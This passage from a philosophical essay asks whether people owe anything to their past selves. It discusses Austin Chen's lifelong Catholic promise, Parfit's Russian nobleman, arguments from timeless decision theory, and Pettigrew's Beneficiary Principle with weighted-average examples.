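It also needs choices that recur. In a well-known example of Derek Parfit's, a young Russian nobleman with left-wing ideals knows that he will be an equally fervent conservative in middle age. In one version, he will inherit $100,000 at sixty. At twenty he can sign a contract giving $50,000 of it to the left, and at sixty he can give $50,000 to the right. Each self prefers to give, whatever the other does, but both would rather give nothing than make two gifts that cancel out. So both selves can gain if neither gives, even though the change of values is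 permanent, and a resolute nobleman would keep his money at both ages.

At sixty, however, he knows whether his younger self signed. If the young man held back, giving to the right will not undo that, and he has no series of similar inheritances ahead to protect. His reason to hold back depends on whether the young man predicted his choice, as with the maker and its successor, and on whether he accepts updateless reasoning. Even if both are true, he would honour the young man's values only by leaving the left unopposed, and could remain a conservative. He might also hold back because he sees the choice as a test of whether he keeps lasting commitments, but then he would be protecting something he still cares about at sixty.

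## A man who keeps a promise he made at seventeen

In *What We Owe the Past*, Austin Chen describes being confirmed as a Catholic at seventeen, which committed him, among other things, to an hour of mass every Sunday for the rest of his life. The choice was easy because being Catholic was what he valued most. At twenty-seven he has a more complicated relationship with the church, but he still aims to go every week and succeeds 95 to 98 per cent of the time. Unlike the drinker, whose old outlook should return by morning, Chen can't expect his to return soon.

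Some of his reasons are ordinary ones about his present life. He likes the company and the singing, and the hour gives him time to pray and to think about ethics. His other reasons concern his past and future selves. He writes that ignoring what he valued at seventeen would be "a kind of murder", because it would erase what remains of someone whose values were real and who was not obviously worse or stupider than he is now. He also wants his thirty-seven-year-old self to take his present commitments seriously, including his work, his relationships and a pledge to give part of his income to charity.

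Chen therefore appeals both to a moral duty to a past person and to a norm that would benefit all his selves. A reader of the essay added an argument from TDT. All these arguments support going to mass, but they depend on different facts.

Chen honours his old faith without trying to recover it. He thinks the obligation has limits because his present values matter too, and he looks for "cheap opportunities" to serve the boy he was. One commenter doubted that the hour was such an opportunity, arguing that nobody can listen to nonsense and sing about it every week without being influenced. If that is right, honouring an old value could slowly restore it without Chen ever choosing this.

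### The argument from timeless decision theory

The reader who brought in TDT thought the argument was fairly straightforward. People in the past were more likely to consider our preferences if they expected us to honour theirs, so both sides could gain from trade. The reader was unsure how much this should affect present decisions, but thought it very unlikely that it should have no effect.

As with the maker and its successor, the argument applies only if the earlier party acted on a forecast of what the later one would do. A mother does this when she saves because she expects her children to respect her will. Chen probably did not do this at seventeen, since nothing in his account suggests that he did anything for his older self on condition that he would later go to mass.

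Another commenter warned that informal talk of TDT easily turns into "reference class tennis". A reference class here is the group of agents whose choices a person counts as linked to his own, and each side in an argument can pick the group that suits its conclusion. Suppose that, by Chen's present values, going to mass loses him 1 unit a week, and he would gain 10 units a week if at thirty-seven he kept up the charitable pledge after losing interest in it. Going to mass is then worthwhile if it makes him more than 10 percentage points likelier to keep up the pledge in that situation.

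The increase might be 30 points if Chen thinks of himself as deciding whether to keep a commitment he has outgrown, because his later self will face the same question. It might be 2 points if he thinks of himself as a doubtful Catholic deciding whether to go to church, because a later decision about charity looks quite different. A critic could also widen the group to include people who vowed at seventeen to continue a family feud, which would make a general policy of keeping old vows look much less attractive.

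Under TDT, whether the same reasoning produces both choices is a matter of fact, not taste. But Chen has little direct evidence about it, and each description of his choice is accurate, so he could easily settle on the most convenient one.

### A rule for all of one's selves

Justis, who edited Chen's essay, suggested thinking of the practice as a promise among all of a person's selves. Each self honours its predecessors' strong commitments up to a point, giving up a little freedom in return for some influence over the future. Someone who breaks too many old commitments also finds it harder to make credible new ones. Chen liked this idea but hesitated to call it "acausal trade", a term for bargains between parties who cannot affect one another.

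Much of the influence Chen's choice has on his later self is causal. One commenter said that how they treated their elders would have no effect on how their children later treated them if the children were not watching. But Chen's later self will remember all those Sundays and may have acquired a habit of keeping promises, so even a causal decision theorist could have a reason to go to mass, just as the drinker could have a reason to stay sober.

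However, the rule benefits Chen only if his later self follows it too, and nothing compels him to. At thirty-seven he might look back fondly on the Sundays and cancel the donations anyway. The words "up to a point" make this easier, because the Sundays are a weak precedent for giving more to an old value. They take one hour a week, and if the pledge takes a tenth of Chen's income, it takes what he earns in four hours of a forty-hour week.

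Another commenter thought working directly toward one's own goals would be more effective than serving other people's in the hope of spreading a norm. If Chen spent the hour volunteering for a charity he supports, he would help the cause now and might also preserve his current values by making himself more likely to care about the cause in ten years.

The philosopher Dale Dorsey has a version of the argument that does not depend on whether later selves copy the practice. As Kauppinen explains in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, a person who starts knitting a sweater needs her later selves to finish it, and expects them to respect her effort. Dorsey thinks something is wrong with expecting this while ignoring the projects of her own past selves. Kauppinen replies that the argument switches between two ideas of the self. If her selves are separate, she may be treating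 an earlier one badly, but she is not failing in a duty to *herself*. If they are all one person, she isn't asking anyone else for a favour, so there is no puzzle.

Kauppinen still thinks that a person can have a reason to make something of past efforts. Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction, can work either with immigrants or with young people, many of whom have drug problems. The jobs are otherwise equally good, but the second would let him put his worst years to use. This need not serve any aim he had then, when he mostly wanted to get drunk. Chen might likewise put his Catholic years to use by teaching ethics, without going to mass. Kauppinen gives no weight to mere past preferences, such as an eleven-year-old's wish to ride a rollercoaster on his fiftieth birthday. On this view, the accountant's wish to fight fires has no weight unless she once did something to pursue it.

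### Whether a past self can gain anything

One of Chen's commenters objected to the idea of a duty to a past person because nothing we do now can affect people in the past. The boy of seventeen will not enjoy it if Chen goes to mass, or suffer if he stays in bed.

Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, holds that people can benefit without feeling anything. On his view, you benefit someone by bringing the world closer to what they permissibly value. For example, you could give to a friend's favourite charity and never tell them. A commenter on *What We Owe the Past* made a similar point with the example of a man who agrees, as a favour, to mow the lawn of someone who is out of town and will never find out whether he did it. It is hard to see why his reason to mow it should depend on whether that person dies the next day or lives another forty years.

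But the person who asked for the favour never stopped wanting it. Chen's values have changed, so his case is closer to the ones Parfit (1984) discusses in *Reasons and Persons*. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. A person who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if she still feels like swimming then. Parfit's desire to be a poet was unconditional. It was his strongest desire from the age of seven to twenty-four, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later came to prefer another career. He lost the desire without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. He expects most people to find it hard to believe that he now has a reason to write poems.

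Parfit uses the example against the theory that a rational person should give equal weight to all the desires she has during her life. A defender could insist that the former poet has a strong reason to write, or could admit that the timing of a desire matters. But a defender who admits this would struggle to explain why future desires should count as much as present ones. In another example, Parfit imagines paying for fifty years into a fund to save Venice and then ceasing to care about the city. If strength and duration both count, his old desires might outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. The example shows how demanding past desires could become if they counted equally, though it does not prove that they count for nothing.

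Chen's promise was for life, so he can't dismiss it as a wish to go to mass for as long as he felt like it. But it may have depended on a judgement he now rejects. Parfit finds it plausible that a person can rationally ignore a desire she lost by changing her mind about what is worth wanting, unless she regards the change as a corruption.

### When the promise rested on a mistake

One of Chen's commenters imagined a man, Alex, who vows at twenty to give money every month for play pumps, which are roundabouts that pump water as children push them. At thirty he learns that the charity does more harm than good. A short presentation would have stopped the younger Alex from making the vow, because he wanted to make the world better. Alex's values have not changed, so he serves his younger self best by giving the money to a better charity.

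It is less clear what Chen's younger self would have said. If he chose confirmation because of beliefs about God that Chen now rejects, the arguments that persuaded Chen might have persuaded him too. One commenter guessed that the younger Chen would have been sympathetic and might have offered, "stop going when it's no longer good for you". But if he valued a Catholic life for its own sake, he could have heard everything Chen now knows and still wanted Chen to go.

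Another commenter thought such questions were simple to settle, because both parties to a promise can agree to drop it, and a past self would agree for the same reasons that persuaded the present one: "You've run that experiment." Chen gave the example of a promise to go to the gym. He feels lazy this morning and thinks he may as well break it, but he doubts that last week's self would agree. The commenter answered that some excuses are better than others, and that last week's self would presumably accept a fire at the gym as an excuse. But the commenter conceded that the present self has to judge the excuse.

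The experiment is good evidence when arguments or new facts caused the change. It is much weaker evidence if Chen drifted away from the church because he moved to another city and made new friends. The same events would have changed the boy, but they would not have shown him that he was wrong. Experience can also teach things that are hard to explain to someone who hasn't had it. A commenter recalled that, while in labour, she asked her future self to think hard before having another child. She plans to have one anyway, because she didn't know then how wonderful life with a newborn would be.

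Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, uses a different test for when former values still bear on a person's good. He describes a Ms Henderson, who gave regularly to her church and intended to do so for life, until dementia left her unable to understand the commitment. She has never revised that value, because she can no longer reflect on it. Franklin-Hall would therefore treat it as her last authentic verdict, and it can still help determine what is good for her. A person who has changed her values and can still understand the old ones is answerable for the change, so her present values take priority.

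By this test, Chen's old values have no special authority over what is good for him, since he can explain what he used to care about and why. The same is true of the accountant. But Franklin-Hall is writing about a person's own interests, and Chen might still have a duty to the boy that goes against his own interests.

### The Russian nobleman and his wife

In the original version of Parfit's Russian example, the young nobleman tries to control his later self with his wife's help. He will inherit vast estates in several years and wants to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his socialist ideals will fade, he signs a document that will automatically give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that if he loses them, she should think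 of him as no longer existing. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

Normally, someone who has received a promise can waive it, whatever its content. Parfit likens this to a general telling his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Yet Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly see herself as still bound, because she made her promise to the young man, who is no longer there to release her.

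Parfit's account of what connects a person over time supports this. Parfit (1973) calls the relation between an experience and the memory of it "direct", along with the relation between an intention and the later act that carries it out. There is *connectedness* when particular direct relations hold, and *continuity* when a chain of them holds. A man who has forgotten a day in his youth may still have continuity of memory with it, if on every day since he remembered the day before. Connectedness has degrees, and when it becomes weak enough, Parfit is willing to speak of earlier and later selves.

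The example helps Chen less than it may seem to, because the wife made her promise to another person and must keep it herself, whereas Chen's younger self made a promise that the older Chen must keep. Parfit notes that I can promise to help you and all your later selves, but if I promise that all my later selves will help you, someone could object that I can commit only my present self. The more Chen has changed, the more the boy resembles a separate person, to whom Chen might owe something but who could not have made a promise on his behalf.

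Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this principle against the nobleman. If one self cannot bind another, the young man was not entitled to sign away land that a later self would inherit. His wife will also have changed in twenty years, so her promise may no longer bind her. Beck adds that if losing his ideals is like dying, then losing them makes her his widow, but the document requires a wife's consent. A less playful objection is that the middle-aged man keeps many of the young man's memories, traits and projects, so he should also keep some of the young man's right to release her.

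A pledge to oneself seems easier to cancel. The Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of someone who pledges to get up at six, is still awake at midnight and decides to sleep in. But a believer's promise at confirmation also involves God and the church, so Chen has to decide what he now believes about them to decide whether he is free to cancel it.

### Debts to selves who made sacrifices

Pettigrew argues that some past selves have a claim on us even if they never asked us to promise anything. He begins with Roshni, whose grandmother worked long hours in hard manual jobs to put Roshni's mother through school, and later put aside painting and country walks to teach Roshni. Roshni knows that her grandmother, who has since died, wanted her to go to university. Pettigrew thinks that if Roshni is slightly inclined not to go, she may reasonably let her grandmother's wish decide the matter.

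He compares her with Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and also to study, since she knew that music might not pay. Two weeks ago she lost all interest in music and began to care most about particle physics. Now, on the same day, some friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. She owes the place partly to the work of past selves who loved music.

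Pettigrew's *Beneficiary Principle* covers both women. Anyone who has justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice by another person has an obligation to give some weight to that person's preferences. In the intrapersonal form, the beneficiary is a person's current self and the sacrifices are those of her past selves. Pettigrew sets several limits:

- The benefit must be just. A daughter whose parents bought her an unfair advantage at an expensive private school does not owe their preferences any weight on that account.
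- A larger sacrifice creates a stronger obligation and requires more weight.
- The obligation is stronger if the beneficiary sought the benefit, or could have given it up and didn't.
- A cost counts as a sacrifice only if the person who bore it neither expected nor intended to get something back.

He is less sure how much the size of the benefit should matter. If two strangers spend an afternoon looking for your lost son, you seem to owe them equally, even though only one of them finds him. But it also seems wrong that you could owe someone a great deal for enormous efforts that did you hardly any good.

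The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to similar principles by arguing that people cannot throw books into your house and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it. This reply suits past selves well because they cannot enforce obligations.

The argument does not require correlated decisions. Roshni's grandmother need not have reasoned as Roshni does or predicted Roshni's choice, and that choice need not be evidence about anyone else's. A causal decision theorist could accept the principle as an ordinary moral obligation. The principle even excludes cases like the maker's, because help given on condition of repayment is an investment rather than a sacrifice.

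That exclusion makes Blandine's case less convincing. If her past selves studied so that she could afford to be a musician, they were investing in their own project, and on Pettigrew's account she owes them nothing. He suggests imagining instead that they wanted to put her in a strong position to choose. But selves who worked to give her a choice have little reason to complain if she chooses physics. The principle applies most clearly to a past self who gave something up for her sake and also happened to love music.

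Pettigrew also considers the objection that Roshni's grandmother kept her values until she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. He replies that a person is a collective of selves, each of which kept its values as long as it existed. He concedes that the two cases would differ if values were estimates of what is objectively worthwhile. Blandine's present estimate would then already take her earlier ones into account, as current beliefs usually do. So his argument does not apply to a person who has simply corrected an error about what is valuable.

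Chen's promise itself creates no debt of this kind, because the boy gave up little by making it and left most of the churchgoing to his later selves. If the boy also made sacrifices for Chen's education without expecting any return, Chen may owe it to him to give some weight to what the boy cared about, and going to mass would be an obvious way to do that.

### How much weight

Pettigrew evaluates an option by taking a weighted average of its value to a person's different selves. Suppose that Blandine could also study physics and play with the band at weekends, and that her future selves will share her present values. Let w be the weight of her past self and 1 − w the weight of the others. With illustrative scores, the options compare as follows:

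| Option | Value to past self | Value to present self | Average if w = 0 | Average if w = 0.2 | Average if w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics only | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Physics, with the band at weekends | 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Band only | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4.4 | 7.2 |

She should play at weekends if w is more than one ninth, and give up physics only if w is more than about 0.53. Either way, she can meet the obligation without caring about music again, so it gives her a reason to honour her past values but not to restore them.

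Pettigrew's wider theory can recommend a change of values, though for a different reason. In one of his examples, Aneri chooses between jobs in the police and in conservation. She would find police work frustrating now, but the training would probably change her values to suit it. Suppose a police career is worth 2 to her past self, 2 to her present self and 18 to the officer she would become, while conservation is worth 6 to all three selves. If her future self has weight w, the police career's weighted average is 2 + 16w, which is higher than conservation's 6 when w is more than one quarter. With equal weights, the police career averages about 7.3.

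A treatment that restored Blandine's love of music might score well in the same way, because it would create future selves delighted to be in a band. The score wouldn't depend on any debt to the past, and a treatment that made her love accountancy might score just as well. Pettigrew recognises that if all selves get equal weight, a person in an oppressive society might have to learn to value the oppression instead of trying to reduce it. He therefore thinks it is often reasonable to give more weight to one's present self and to selves with similar values.

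He applies this to Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities but expects that when he retires he will want his children to have the money. Fernando can give his retired self's values less weight because they are far from his own, and sign up. But once he has retired, he can give his younger self's generous values less weight for the same reason. The more a person has changed, the more a past self's claim must depend on the sacrifices that self made.

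Pettigrew does not say exactly how much weight those sacrifices should get, even in a later summary of his view, Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), where he writes only that "perhaps" they create an obligation. Blandine could accept everything he says and still be unsure whether she owes her past selves every weekend or one concert a year.
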